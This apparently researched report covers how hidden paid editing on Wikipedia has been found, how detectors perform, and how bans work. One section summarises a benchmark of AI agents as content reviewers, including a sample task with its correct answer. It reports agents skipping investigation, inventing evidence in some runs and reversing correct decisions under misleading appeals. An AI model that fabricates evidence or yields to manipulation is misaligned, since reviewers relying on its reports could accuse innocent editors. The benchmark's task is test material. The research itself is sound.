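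CheckUser keeps technical records for only a short time, which also limited what investigators could learn about earlier activity. In its announcement, the Foundation covered edits from the end of April to early August 2015, roughly the period for which records survived, and said the scheme had probably started earlier. Any accounts the group had abandoned by spring would have been much harder to link to it.

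The Foundation's staff took part in this investigation. In the Wiki-PR case two years earlier, the Foundation had only monitored the volunteers' work until a journalist broke the story, according to The Signpost. A source close to the volunteers' investigation told The Signpost (2013) that the Wiki-PR case may have involved more than 12,000 articles.

### Comparing languages: the David Woodard articles

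In late 2024, the subject with articles in the most language editions of Wikipedia was David Woodard, a relatively obscure American artist and musician, who eventually had articles in 335 languages. In *The article in the most languages*, Grnrchst (2025) investigated how this had happened and uncovered what may be the largest self-promotion campaign in Wikipedia's history, which used about 200 accounts and even more proxy addresses.

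Grnrchst, a Wikipedia editor, went through all 335 articles and recorded who had created each one. Established editors with no apparent link to the campaign had created only six, beginning with the German article in 2010 and the English one in 2014. The rest came from one prolific account, Swmmng, from people editing without logging in, or from accounts used for little besides writing about Woodard.

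The campaign changed its methods over the years. In March 2014 an account uploaded a close-up photograph of Woodard, and two hours later somebody using a French proxy added it to the English article. Between August 2017 and March 2019 Swmmng created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages, one every six days on average. Most were very short, and Grnrchst thinks they were probably machine translations. From December 2021 to June 2025, 183 new accounts each created one more article about him. Each account put a single image on its user page, made dozens of small edits to unrelated articles, created the Woodard article, made about a dozen more small edits and then stopped.

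Volunteers on a small wiki would have taken any one of these accounts for an ordinary newcomer. Its other edits were harmless, and its article also existed in dozens of other languages, which must have made the subject look important. An editor on the Wikipedia in Tumbuka, a southern African language, recalled the "hope and joy" of thinking that a small community had gained another native speaker. The routine was obvious only to someone who compared all 183 accounts.

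Small details helped connect the accounts. Woodard's middle name, James, began to appear in new articles in 2023, and then a series of accounts and IP addresses in Prague added it to dozens of older articles. Accounts also added the same photographs to different articles, with identical edit summaries. On English Wikipedia alone, Grnrchst found Woodard's name inserted into at least 93 other articles, including those on pliers and the brown pelican.

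Many of the IP addresses belonged to proxies, so a South Korean address could add an article in Pennsylvania Dutch, but a recurring cluster from Prague, where Woodard had moved, was useful evidence. With temporary accounts, an editor without special access could not see such a cluster in new edits. Grnrchst also had to rule out an American music company with the same name as the Swmmng account. Its founder said the company was not involved and had never heard of Woodard.

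A sockpuppet investigation later confirmed the links between the accounts. Grnrchst concluded that Woodard or someone close to him had run them, and inferred this from the accounts' interests, their base in Prague and photographs that seemed to require personal access. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the accounts belonged together. Nothing in the case shows that a client paid an agency, so it is best described as an undisclosed conflict of interest. The methods used to find it would work equally well on paid editors.

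The campaign could have ended six years earlier. On March 11, 2019, a volunteer left Swmmng a message asking about the articles. Swmmng never answered, but the mass creation stopped that day. Nobody pursued the question, and two years later the articles began to appear again. Editors on Italian Wikipedia noticed something odd about their edition's article, deleted it, and kept it deleted when an account tried to restore it. But each language edition governs itself, and a deletion on one does not alert editors on the other 300.

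The response was quick once the whole pattern was public. Wikimedia's stewards, volunteers who look after wikis too small to handle such problems themselves, deleted 235 articles after a preliminary report. Grnrchst published the full findings on June 30, 2025, and contacted the remaining wikis so that each community could decide for itself. A month later, 20 articles were left.

### Membership records: GlobalLogic and OpenStreetMap

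The foundation behind OpenStreetMap identified a suspicious group from its membership applications, without examining any edits. The foundation's members elect its board, so companies that depend on the map have a reason to care who can vote. On November 15, 2018, the foundation received 100 new applications, when it had about 1,040 members. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15* records that most of the applicants' email addresses were linked to one IP address. That address belonged to GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that edited the map for other businesses and whose edits had already drawn complaints.

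The date attracted attention because it was the cut-off for being eligible to vote in that year's board election. The foundation interpreted its rules to mean that people had to join before November 15, so the new members had missed the deadline by hours. Guillaume Rischard, a volunteer in the group that administers memberships, noticed the applications, and the board heard about them five days after they arrived. The board had seven days in which it could reject new members without giving a reason, but it voted down a proposal to do so. The 100 applicants became members but could not vote in the coming election.

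The address showed that the applicants were probably in the same workplace, but not whether they had joined by choice, which was the point in dispute. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *GlobalLogic* quotes a company manager who wrote to a mailing list in early December that GlobalLogic had encouraged its team to take part in the community and that more than 100 of them had registered "voluntarily".

Rischard and a colleague, Steve Friedl, spent more than a month checking that story against the records. According to slides from State of the Map (2019), the project's conference, all the applicants had chosen the same class of membership and the same email provider, left out their OpenStreetMap usernames, and typed their names without capitals. Their payments had also taken unusually long to go through. A hundred people who each decided to join would be unlikely to fill in a form so uniformly. The investigators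 could also compare the GlobalLogic sign-ups with what they called a "fortuitous French control group."

Steve Friedl and Guillaume Rischard (2019) concluded that the staff had not signed up individually and that GlobalLogic's explanations were contradictory and not credible. They strongly suspected an attempt to influence the election but said they did not know the motive. Rischard also had a stake, as a candidate in that election, but his stake was public and others can judge the uniform records for themselves. GlobalLogic offered to withdraw the memberships in February 2019, and the board accepted.

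An organisation that admits members can ask for a name, an email address and a payment, and can compare these records with others. Wikipedia asks for almost nothing when someone opens an account, so its investigators must wait for suspicious behaviour.

### How long discovery took

The time before discovery matters for training data because any snapshot taken before then may include the hidden editor's work. The table shows the time from the first known edit (for GlobalLogic, the sign-up) until the public or the people running the project found out.

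| Case | Route | Known size | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meehan's office | Press report | One biography; a wider search found over 1,000 congressional edits | July 2005 to January 2006 | 6 months |
| Gutknecht's office | Account name and network address | One passage, removed twice | July to August 2006 | 3 weeks |
| Diebold | Network address (WikiScanner) | 15 paragraphs | November 2005 to August 2007 | 21 months |
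| Bell Pottinger | Undercover reporting and linked accounts | At least 10 accounts | Start unclear; December 2011 | Unknown |
| Portland Communications | Outside scrutiny | At least one client's article | Start unclear; January 2012 | Unknown |
| Wiki-PR | Suspicious activity, then linked accounts | About 250 accounts; possibly over 12,000 articles | 2012 or earlier to October 2013 | At least 9 months |
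| Orangemoody | Behaviour and CheckUser | 381 accounts; 210 articles deleted | April 2015 or earlier to August 2015 | At least 4 months |
| Woodard | Comparison of languages | About 200 accounts; 335 languages | March 2014 to June 2025 | 11 years |
| GlobalLogic | Membership records | 100 memberships | November 15 to 20, 2018 | 5 days |

The fastest discovery happened because somebody was already checking a short list before an election, while the slowest involved a campaign spread over hundreds of separate wikis that nobody was responsible for checking as a whole. The cases are too few and too different for an average discovery time to mean much.

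A much larger study had more encouraging results. In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec examined more than 20,000 hoaxes, which were articles about things someone had made up. Editors flagged about 90% of them within an hour of a volunteer's first review. They found the rest much more slowly, and about 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year. A hoax that gets past the first check may stay up for a long time because few people have a reason to check it again.

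Hidden promotion is probably harder to catch than a hoax. A volunteer who searches for an invented battle and finds no trace of it has good grounds to delete the article. A search for David Woodard would have confirmed that he exists and makes art. The furniture company's employee added nothing false, and a reader who doesn't already know about the recall can't search for the missing sentence about it. Kumar and colleagues also studied whole new articles, which volunteers check more closely than changes to old ones. Their figures measure how well Wikipedia's first check works against outright invention, and they aren't evidence that 90% of covert advertising disappears within an hour.

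Even completely made-up articles can fool careful readers. When the researchers showed people a hoax next to a genuine article, people picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Large networks are easier to find than lone editors. Suppose, for illustration, that each hidden account has a 1% chance of making somebody suspicious, and that one suspicious account is enough to expose its whole network. A network of 381 accounts then has a 1 − 0.99³⁸¹, or about 98%, chance of being found, compared with 1% for a lone account. If one such network and 10,000 lone accounts were at work, volunteers would probably find the whole network but only about 100 of the lone accounts. The network would then make up around four fifths of the accounts they caught, but less than 4% of all the hidden accounts.

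Real networks are less fragile than this because investigators may miss some of the accounts. Real freelancers may also have a better than 99% chance of escaping notice. For instance, the Upwork seller whom Bilby described in 2023 gave volunteers very little to connect.

Each method also finds people who are careless in a particular way. WikiScanner caught staff who edited from the office without logging in. Comparing editing habits catches operators who repeat themselves, and CheckUser catches those who reuse a connection within three months. An employee who edits from home, on one account, with a varied and useful record on other subjects, might avoid all these methods. The cases journalists report also skew toward well-known organizations, because a story about the CIA or a beer brand will attract more readers than one about a regional plumbing supplier.

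The times in the table are biased too, in both directions. The table leaves out campaigns that are still undetected, some of which may outlast Woodard's. Where technical records had expired, as with Orangemoody, the campaign probably began earlier than the known start. The table also leaves out the obvious advertisements that volunteers delete every day, because these never become famous cases. Including them would make the typical time much shorter.

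To estimate how much paid editing goes undiscovered, researchers would have to take a random sample of articles or accounts and investigate each one equally thoroughly, including those nobody suspected. Even then, they would miss any editor who had left no trace. A list of scandals can show which methods have worked and how long they took, but it can't be used to estimate what share of Wikipedia was secretly paid for.

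## Can software detect undisclosed paid editing?

Volunteers can investigate only a tiny share of the edits to Wikipedia. According to *ORES* (2019), a paper on the scoring system of the same name, people edit English Wikipedia about 142,000 times a day. ORES estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging, which helps patrollers decide what to check first for vandalism, and they undo most damaging edits within seconds. But a well-written advertisement doesn't look like damage, so detecting it requires a different kind of software.

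By August 2016, Wikimedia's developers and volunteers were discussing a model to detect paid editing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Epic] Paid editing (COI) detection model*, a page on the projects' public task tracker, lists signs that experienced volunteers looked for, including a long new article from an account with fewer than 50 edits to articles, references to press-release services, a section on awards, and an account named after the company it wrote about. The developers expected labelled examples to be easy to find, and a volunteer suggested starting with the 381 Orangemoody accounts.

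### The first detector for paid articles

In *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020) made what they describe as the first attempt to identify undisclosed paid articles automatically. Earlier programs had looked for promotional language or sockpuppets. Theirs was a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled "paid" and "unpaid" which measurable traits distinguish the two.

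*Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020* (Bayer, 2020) combines a published list of 1,006 undisclosed paid accounts from 23 past sockpuppet investigations with 98 accounts that Bayer's team identified by hand. For comparison, the team used articles created in March 2019 by people who had fewer than 200 edits and who, when checked, did not appear to be paid. The 200-edit limit made the test usefully harder, since a program that merely recognised newcomers would have flagged the comparison group too.

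The team used these examples to build one dataset of articles and another of editors. The article traits included the number of categories a page belonged to. The editor traits included the average time between consecutive edits and the percentage of edits smaller than 10 bytes, or about ten characters.

That percentage was one of the most useful clues. A new account can publish an article directly only after a few days and about ten edits. Paid editors often make ten trivial changes to qualify and then publish the article a client has ordered.

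The team tried three standard methods for combining the traits. Logistic regression weights each trait and adds them up, a support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, and a random forest combines the votes of many small decision trees.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.983 and an average precision of 0.913 when it used article and editor traits together. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen paid article higher than a randomly chosen unpaid one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Average precision is the share of flagged articles that really are paid, averaged over stricter and looser settings. For recognising paid editors rather than paid articles, Joshi and colleagues report scores of 0.94 and 0.92.

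Their classifier also beat ORES at finding paid articles. That is a low bar, because ORES was never meant to find them.

The excellent scores measure only how well the program sorted examples that the team had collected. In the comments under Bayer's article, SmartSE, an editor who had compiled the dataset, described trying the program on articles it had not been given before. It classified half of them as paid, which SmartSE called "clearly not much help in practice". SmartSE added that the researchers might have improved the program since then, although its published scores were similar to the earlier ones.

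This is one volunteer's recollection, and it includes no count of the articles or check of each flag. Still, it is hard to believe that half of the articles were secretly paid for. The comment is the only report here of how the program performed outside its own dataset. Wikimedia's task for building such a detector is still open, at low priority.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can make few mistakes on both paid and unpaid articles and still be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 new articles are covertly paid, and that a detector catches 90% of the paid articles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 paid articles and 495 unpaid ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

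| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly paid | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not covertly paid | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 585 articles, but only 90 of them are paid, so about 15% of its flags are correct. Unpaid articles outnumber paid ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces many errors. If 10% of the articles were paid, two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct.

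AUROC measures how often a detector scores a paid article above an unpaid one, regardless of how common each kind is. The proportion of flags that are false depends on how common paid articles are. Nobody knows that for Wikipedia, so a published AUROC isn't enough to work out how many flags would be false.

The detector in the example can't establish that an article was paid for, but it is quite good at picking out articles to check. A volunteer would have to read about 100 new articles chosen at random to find one paid one, but only six or seven flagged ones. Whether this helps depends on what happens after an article is flagged. If a volunteer reads it and fixes the promotional parts, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If an administrator blocks whoever wrote it, the false alarms in the example lead to 495 wrongful blocks.

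In the discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, one person warned that outside developers might build tools on the model without realising that many of the editors it flagged had followed the rules. SmartSE replied that the model would only help people choose what to review.

### What caught editors can teach a model

Besides false alarms, another difficulty is that the labels come from paid editors who were caught. One contributor to the Phabricator discussion described the typical account in the data. It is new, makes around ten minor edits, and stops editing for at least a week, then posts a perfectly formatted promotional article about a barely notable subject and never edits again.

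A classifier trained on such accounts can detect that routine, and it would have helped against the Woodard campaign, whose accounts followed a similar one. But it won't learn to recognise a paid editor who spends a year improving railway articles between jobs, because nobody has caught that editor and added the account to the training data as a paid example. Worse, some undetected paid work may be labelled "unpaid" in the comparison group, which trains the classifier to treat careful paid editing as unpaid.

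Testing does not reveal the gap if the test examples also come from people who were caught. A program could score 0.98 on them and still miss nearly every competent professional. Bayer also suggests that the 23 investigations might mostly reflect the habits of a few agencies. The list of 1,006 accounts came out in April 2018, but the comparison articles date from March 2019, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the two periods as well as between paid and unpaid work.

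This classifier cannot catch the furniture company's employee. It checks for paid articles by examining the page and the account that created it, and the employee only deleted a sentence from a page that somebody else wrote.

Paid editors can also read about the research. They can easily avoid the most effective clue, which is making ten trivial edits to earn extra rights, by making ten substantial edits instead. A volunteer asked for the discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator to be made private for this reason, and SmartSE mentioned withholding some traits.

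In the comments on Bayer's article, Bri, an editor who had supplied some of the labelled data, argued that evasion matters less than it seems. Bri suspected that firms with rich corporate clients would adapt quickly, but that most paid editing came from less sophisticated sellers who could not. Software could catch those sellers' work, Bri argued, and leave people more time for the rest. Another commenter, Nemo, thought this would concentrate effort on the least consequential cases. Bri has the better argument about saving labour, as long as nobody takes a drop in clumsy advertisements to mean that paid editing is in decline.

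None of this software detects payment itself. A fan of a band may write as gushingly as its publicist, and one volunteer asked how a program could tell them apart. Halfak, one of the developers, suggested using a model to judge whether an editor was pushing a point of view and a simple lookup to check whether the editor had declared an interest. This would avoid flagging paid editors who had disclosed, but it would still flag the fan, who has no interest to declare. Such a detector finds promotion without a disclosure, which volunteers want to remove whether or not anyone paid for it.

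### Linking accounts by their edit summaries

Later work has focused on the narrower question of whether several accounts belong to one person. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected 23,610 sockpuppet investigations. For each, they gathered the confirmed sockpuppets' edits and other people's edits to the same articles during the same period. The software used only the page title and the edit summary as input.

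Earlier systems usually pooled all the investigations and learned what sockpuppets have in common. But one operator may write long, fussy summaries and another may write "fix" every time. Meta-learning trains a model so that it can adapt to a new operator from a few examples. The version used here, called Reptile, repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy the general model.
2. Train the copy briefly on one investigation.
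3. Move the general model part of the way towards the trained copy.

The third step replaces the general model's numerical settings, θ, with θ + ε(θ′ − θ), where θ′ stands for the trained copy's settings. Raszewski and De Kock set ε to 0.2, so the general model moves a fifth of the way toward the trained copy each time. After thousands of investigations, its settings let it learn a new operator's habits quickly.

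The test resembled a real case more closely than earlier ones had. Investigators normally start with one suspicious account and look for others that belong with it, so the researchers trained the software on the most active account in each group and tested whether it could find the other accounts' edits. Earlier studies had trained on a mixture of accounts from the same group, which could reveal an operator's attempts to vary their style. After dropping investigations with too few edits, the researchers trained the general model on 12,194 cases and tested it on 1,355 others.

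| Approach | AUROC (out of 100) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.1 | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| Simple classifier on a standard language model | 65.7 | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Fuller model, trained on each case alone | 68.3 | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| Fuller model, first trained on all earlier cases pooled | 62.7 | 51.5% | 74.8% |
| Fuller model with meta-learning | 79.0 | 69.4% | 70.8% |
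| Best possible with these clues | 96.7 | 95.4% | 81.7% |

Precision is the share of flagged edits that came from sockpuppets, and recall is the share of sockpuppet edits that the software flagged. Meta-learning improved precision by about ten percentage points and hardly changed recall, so its main benefit was fewer false accusations. The benefit held even in cases with only 10 to 20 sockpuppet edits to learn from.

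The last row falls short of 100 because about a quarter of the edits had no summary, so the software could not tell them apart. Results also varied a lot between cases. In one investigation, meta-learning raised the AUROC from 69 to 91. In another, the AUROC was only 54 because the operator usually left the summary blank and otherwise wrote a word or two, as many innocent editors do.

Even the best system was wrong on three of every ten edits it flagged, and the test conditions favored it because roughly a third of the edits came from sockpuppets. The averages imply that it flagged around 16% of the edits that didn't come from sockpuppets. If only 1% of the edits in a queue came from sockpuppets, about 4% of its flags would be correct. The system is much better suited to checking accounts that are already under suspicion.

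Raszewski and De Kock say the software cannot replace investigations by people. They suggest using it as extra evidence in an open case or as a reason to start one. They also warn that some people keep a second account for their own safety, and that the software has no safeguard against exposing them. As with CheckUser, a match does not show that anyone was paid. Raszewski and De Kock expect that operators may use AI to rewrite their edits to hide their style.

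### AI agents as reviewers

Investigators at Stanford found that tools could find suspicious pages but that people had to piece together the evidence of a coordinated effort. Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* lists tools that show who added a passage, what else an account has edited across Wikimedia's sites, and when interest in a page jumped. An AI agent, a language model that can open pages and act in several steps, might be able to piece together some of this evidence.

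*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents 750 tasks that test this kind of work, 300 of them about Wikipedia. The tasks are adapted from real disputes, sometimes with fictionalised details. Each starts with a review ticket, which often points to the wrong answer, and the decisive evidence is on other pages.

One task concerns the article on Krka, a Slovenian drug company. In the original text, a Slovenian regulator fines the company €4 million for restricting imports, and the European Commission opens a review. An editor replaces this with "reached a negotiated agreement with Slovenian regulators concerning distribution practices." The editor's account is two years old and has made 142 edits, 85% of them to articles about the drug industry. In the edit summary, the editor claims to be making the tone more neutral.

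Like the deletion of the sentence about the recall, this change is grammatical and calm, and it removes what the company would want removed. The agent can approve the edit, flag it, revert it or pass it to somebody more senior. It should first check how Wikipedia covers other drug companies. The article on Lundbeck, a Danish firm, names the regulator and gives the amount of the company's fine, so the new wording about Krka is vague by comparison. The correct answer is to flag the edit for discussion.

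That answer is suitably cautious, because a pharmacist with no link to Krka might also spend 85% of their time on such articles. The researchers know the account is affiliated only because they wrote the case that way. On the real site, a reviewer could object to the missing facts without knowing who removed them.

The researchers tested eight models on 35 of the Wikipedia tasks, seven from each of five categories. An agent got full marks for the best decision and 0.8 for an acceptable substitute, so the scores below are average marks, not the share of correct answers.

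| Type of task | Average decision score |
|---|---|
| A claim that another article contradicts | 76.6% |
| A good edit that an automatic filter has flagged | 73.6% |
| A false claim with a real but irrelevant citation | 63.8% |
| Conflict of interest | 45.6% |
| Coordinated editing by three accounts | 10.2% |

The agents did worst on the two categories that matter most for detecting undisclosed paid editing. In the coordinated cases, three accounts make similar changes to one article within a short time, and no single edit is enough to reveal the coordination.

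The agents did poorly mainly because they hardly investigated. Each task required them to visit three or four pages, the first of which opened automatically. On average they reached about 30% of the required pages, which means they usually stopped at the first one. When given hints about where to look, they visited slightly more pages, but their average decision score on Wikipedia tasks didn't change, and five of the eight models did worse.

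Some agents also made up evidence. Invented facts appeared in 12.6% of runs across all tasks, and in 14% to 24% of runs on the Wikipedia tasks, depending on the model. A volunteer who relied on an agent's report might accuse someone because of an edit that never happened.

In another test, on shopping and Reddit tasks, the researchers sent agents a misleading appeal after the agents had made a correct decision. The GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions and the Gemini model 52%. Wikipedia's paid editors often argue their case on talk pages, so an agent this easily swayed would be a poor reviewer there too, though nobody tested that directly.

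Seven tasks per category is a small sample, and the agents could take no more than 25 steps. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Sakib and colleagues also left out systems with a separate step for checking evidence. The results are a good reason to test an agent on cases like Krka before trusting it, but they don't show the limit of what agents can do.

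### Finding undeclared AI-written text

Wikipedia's volunteers face a similar problem with people who paste in chatbot text without disclosing it, though the text sometimes shows signs of its origin. Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and professionals to edit Wikipedia, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* that English Wikipedia adopted a guideline in March 2026 that bans adding text from generative AI chatbots.

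The headline of IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) makes the ban sound broader than it is. The guideline still allows AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting, so even a detector that recognised AI text perfectly would flag some legitimate work. The paid-editing rules also allow some of what a detector would flag.

Much of the work of cleaning up AI-generated text on Wikipedia falls to WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group formed in 2023. Ellia Lebleu, one of its founders, told 404 Media in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that members had noticed unnatural writing on the site and produced similar text with ChatGPT. This gave them a list of stock phrases to search for. They could generate as many known examples as they liked, but nobody can do the same for undisclosed paid editing that has escaped detection.

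The stock phrases in AI-written text change as the models change, and people use them too. According to the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), the volunteers now spend more of their time checking sources. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, they found an AI-written passage that cited German and French works. Both works existed, but neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different species.

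The project's guide tells volunteers to start with a suspicious sentence, check whether its source supports it, and then look through the editor's other recent additions. It also advises them to talk to the editor first. Detection software may help them choose where to look, but it can miss paraphrased text or text from an unfamiliar model.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that administrators can delete some AI-written articles without the usual discussion. The page must show clear signs of machine generation, and 林 notes that a high detector score is not enough by itself. This keeps a detector's false alarms from leading directly to deletions.

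Estimates of how many new articles contain AI text depend on the detector and on whose articles it checks. In a 2024 study, researchers reported that 4.36% of 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created that August contained significant AI-generated content. But the two detectors they used agreed on only 45 articles, or 1.5%. The Signpost criticised the researchers for not counting how many of the articles in the 4.36% volunteers had already flagged or deleted. Most of the 45 carried a warning, though often only that the article lacked sources.

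Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles (5.8%) from the organization's own courses since 2022. The writers had teachers and training, so the figure may not hold for newcomers in general.

Wiki Education acts on Pangram's flags because it has found that flagged text is likely to fail verification, meaning that the cited source does not support the article's claim. A reviewer can check this without proving who or what wrote the passage. Checking sources would also catch some paid editing, such as praise that no independent source supports, but it would miss the furniture company's employee, who left every remaining sentence correctly sourced.

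## Do bans stop paid editing?

Once volunteers have identified a hidden paid editor, administrators can block the editor's accounts and the community can ban the firm behind them. A block reliably stops an account, but a firm is harder to stop because it can open new accounts, trade under another name or pay somebody else to do the editing. Two firms, Wiki-PR and Portland Communications, drew public attention for covert editing more than a decade ago, and journalists have reported what each allegedly did next.

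### From a warning to public censure

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Any editor | Tells somebody about the disclosure rules and asks them to comply |
| Block | An administrator | Stops an account or IP address from editing one wiki |
| Deletion | An administrator, usually after a discussion | Removes a whole article |
| Community ban | Volunteers, by consensus | Forbids a person or firm to edit one wiki under any name |
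| Foundation ban | The Wikimedia Foundation | Forbids a person to edit any Wikimedia site |
| Legal letter | The Foundation's lawyers | Demands that the editing stop and raises the prospect of a lawsuit |
| Professional censure | A professional body | Condemns the conduct publicly and may discipline a member |

The order is only rough, because an established agency may fear criticism from its own profession more than a block, while an anonymous freelancer has no professional reputation to lose.

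A warning gives honest newcomers a chance to disclose, but sockpuppetry brings harsher treatment. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy provides for blocking every related account, banning the person who runs them, and publishing on the site all the accounts and IP addresses they used. Volunteers can also use the published list to review each account's edits and make repairs.

Deletion takes away what the client paid for. English Wikipedia's administrators may delete a page without discussion if a banned or blocked person created it under a new account and nobody else has contributed much to it. This helps against groups that sell whole articles, such as Orangemoody, but not against someone who changes an existing article on a legitimate subject. Volunteers have to find and undo those changes one at a time.

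A ban makes that work a little easier, because any editor may revert a banned person's later edits without giving another reason, but nobody has to. If an administrator blocked the furniture company's employee, the article would still lack the sentence about the recall until somebody put it back.

Sending a legal letter requires the recipient's real name and address. The letter cannot force anyone to stop, and the Foundation added its mediation clause in 2023 partly because some sellers ignored such letters.

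Professional bodies can criticise people whom Wikipedia's volunteers cannot reach. After the scandals of 2011 and 2012, Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) worked with Wikipedia's volunteers on guidance for its profession. Tom Watson, the MP who had exposed Portland, supported the plan, and CIPR quoted him as saying that the bad press had hurt the firms and their clients as well as Wikipedia. Under the guidance, which appeared in June 2012, practitioners were to suggest changes instead of editing articles about their own organisation or brand.

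In October 2013, CIPR condemned Wiki-PR for selling a service that the guidance ruled out (CIPR, 2013). CIPR's president-elect, Stephen Waddington, said there was "zero gain to be had" from subverting an online community's rules. The institute enforces its code of conduct against its own members, so it could embarrass Wiki-PR, a Texas company, but had no obvious way to punish it.

### Wiki-PR and Status Labs

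Jordan French and Darius Fisher founded Wiki-PR in Austin, Texas, in 2010. The firm offered to "directly edit your page" for a starting price of $500 to $1,000, according to Newslinger's special report in The Signpost, *Are reputation management operatives scrubbing Wikipedia articles?* (2019). The Washington Times (2013) reported that the firm's hidden accounts had created, edited or maintained several thousand articles for paying clients.

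Administrators blocked more than 250 accounts, and by October 25, 2013, English Wikipedia's volunteers had banned Wiki-PR. The Foundation's lawyers sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter on November 19. Wiki-PR had received nearly every sanction in the table within about two months.

The blocks missed some of the network. More than three months after the first revelations, The Signpost reported that volunteers were still finding Wiki-PR's accounts and suspected eleven more. It also noted that French had given inconsistent figures for the operation's size, telling one interviewer that about 45 people worked there and The Wall Street Journal that it had "hundreds" of editors. Without a reliable figure, volunteers could not know how much of the network they had found.

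*How the 1 Percent Manipulate Google Search To Protect Their Online Image* (Low, 2019) reprints an investigation by Rachael Levy of The Wall Street Journal into what Wiki-PR's founders did next. The ban covered the firm's employees, contractors and owners, and anyone who profited from editing English Wikipedia "on behalf of Wiki-PR.com or its founders". The words "or its founders" seem meant to cover a change of company name. French and Fisher had already started a second company with a third partner in 2012, Status Labs, which manages clients' online reputations.

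Former employees told the Journal that Status Labs kept secretly editing clients' pages after the ban. One person said that Citadel, a hedge fund, hired the company in 2015 to edit information about the fund's investments and its founder's art collection. An account called Jppcap made the changes without disclosing a client. Citadel's spokesman said the changes corrected factual errors.

In 2016 Jppcap also worked on the article about Theranos, a blood-testing company. The Journal had revealed the previous October that Theranos's technology did not work as claimed. Newslinger went through the article's history and found 26 edits by Jppcap: one in April, six in May and 19 in October. Two of the May edits removed mentions of the company's chief operating officer, who had just left, and another deleted a description of Theranos's operations as "secretive".

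The October edits went further. The article had described restrictions that the US Food and Drug Administration placed on the company's tests, and one edit changed these to a voluntary suspension by Theranos. In the edit summary, Jppcap claimed to be reducing bias. Other summaries described embarrassing passages as duplicates or as collections of quotations. The edits would have looked like tidying to a volunteer who skimmed the list of changes.

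Anyone can check these edits in the public history, but the claim that Status Labs operated the account depends on unnamed sources. The company's lawyer declined to discuss its clients or methods and said an internal ethics committee vetted each client. If the sources are right, Status Labs broke the disclosure rule and probably the ban, because Fisher had co-founded both companies and still ran Status Labs in 2019.

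Newslinger found that the last formal investigation of Wiki-PR's sockpuppets was in July 2013, and that both companies had then offered their services online for six years without attracting editors' attention. The ban allowed volunteers to remove the work of anyone editing for the founders, but did not help them recognise that work.

In 2019 questions from the Journal led Wikipedia to delete its article on a former bank executive who, according to people familiar with the matter, had used Status Labs. The article had become the first result in a Google search for his name, pushing down news coverage. Anne Clin, an editor involved in the decision, said the executive had never been notable enough for an article. The Journal did not report who wrote it, but deleting it took a valuable search result away from its subject, which blocking the writer's account would not have done.

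The companies' prices don't show whether the ban made covert editing riskier. Wiki-PR charged less than $1,000 a month to look after an article in 2013, while one client of Status Labs later paid $4,000 to $5,000 a month. Sellers might well have charged more if enforcement had increased their risk, but the two fees bought different things. Status Labs was also getting flattering articles about that client onto websites made to look like independent news outlets. Wiki-PR's website was still online in October 2026, but that doesn't show it had any customers.

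### Portland and its subcontractors

In January 2012, Watson discovered that somebody at Portland had tried to remove Stella Artois, a beer owned by one of the firm's clients, from a Wikipedia page listing the meanings of "wife-beater", a British nickname for the beer. Portland did not deny making changes for clients but said it had made them openly and within Wikipedia's rules.

In January 2026 Claire Wilmot of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that, according to insiders, Portland kept offering the service after that embarrassment but paid outsiders to do the work. One contractor, Web3 Consulting, used a network of 26 sockpuppets. *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), a notice about the story from the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, describes the arrangement as paying an editor to "launder" pages for high-profile clients.

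The network's edits hid critical reporting about Qatar before the 2022 football World Cup, obscured a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen, and favoured one side in a Libyan power struggle. Administrators blocked the first accounts in 2020, but the network kept operating until a larger takedown in 2024. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* dates some of the network's edits to 2021, so the first blocks did not stop the operator.

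Portland replied that it did not endorse editing Wikipedia, that the practice had never been widespread among its employees, and that current staff did not do it. The last two points are about the firm's own staff, while the Bureau's allegation is mainly about contractors.

Hiring a contractor protects an agency. Even if volunteers link all 26 accounts to one person, they have identified only the contractor. The contractor's invoices would identify the agency, and the agency's invoices would identify the client, but volunteers can see neither. Nobody could have reconstructed the arrangement from Wikipedia's public history alone. Wilmot's investigation took a year and a half and relied on former Portland employees who were willing to talk.

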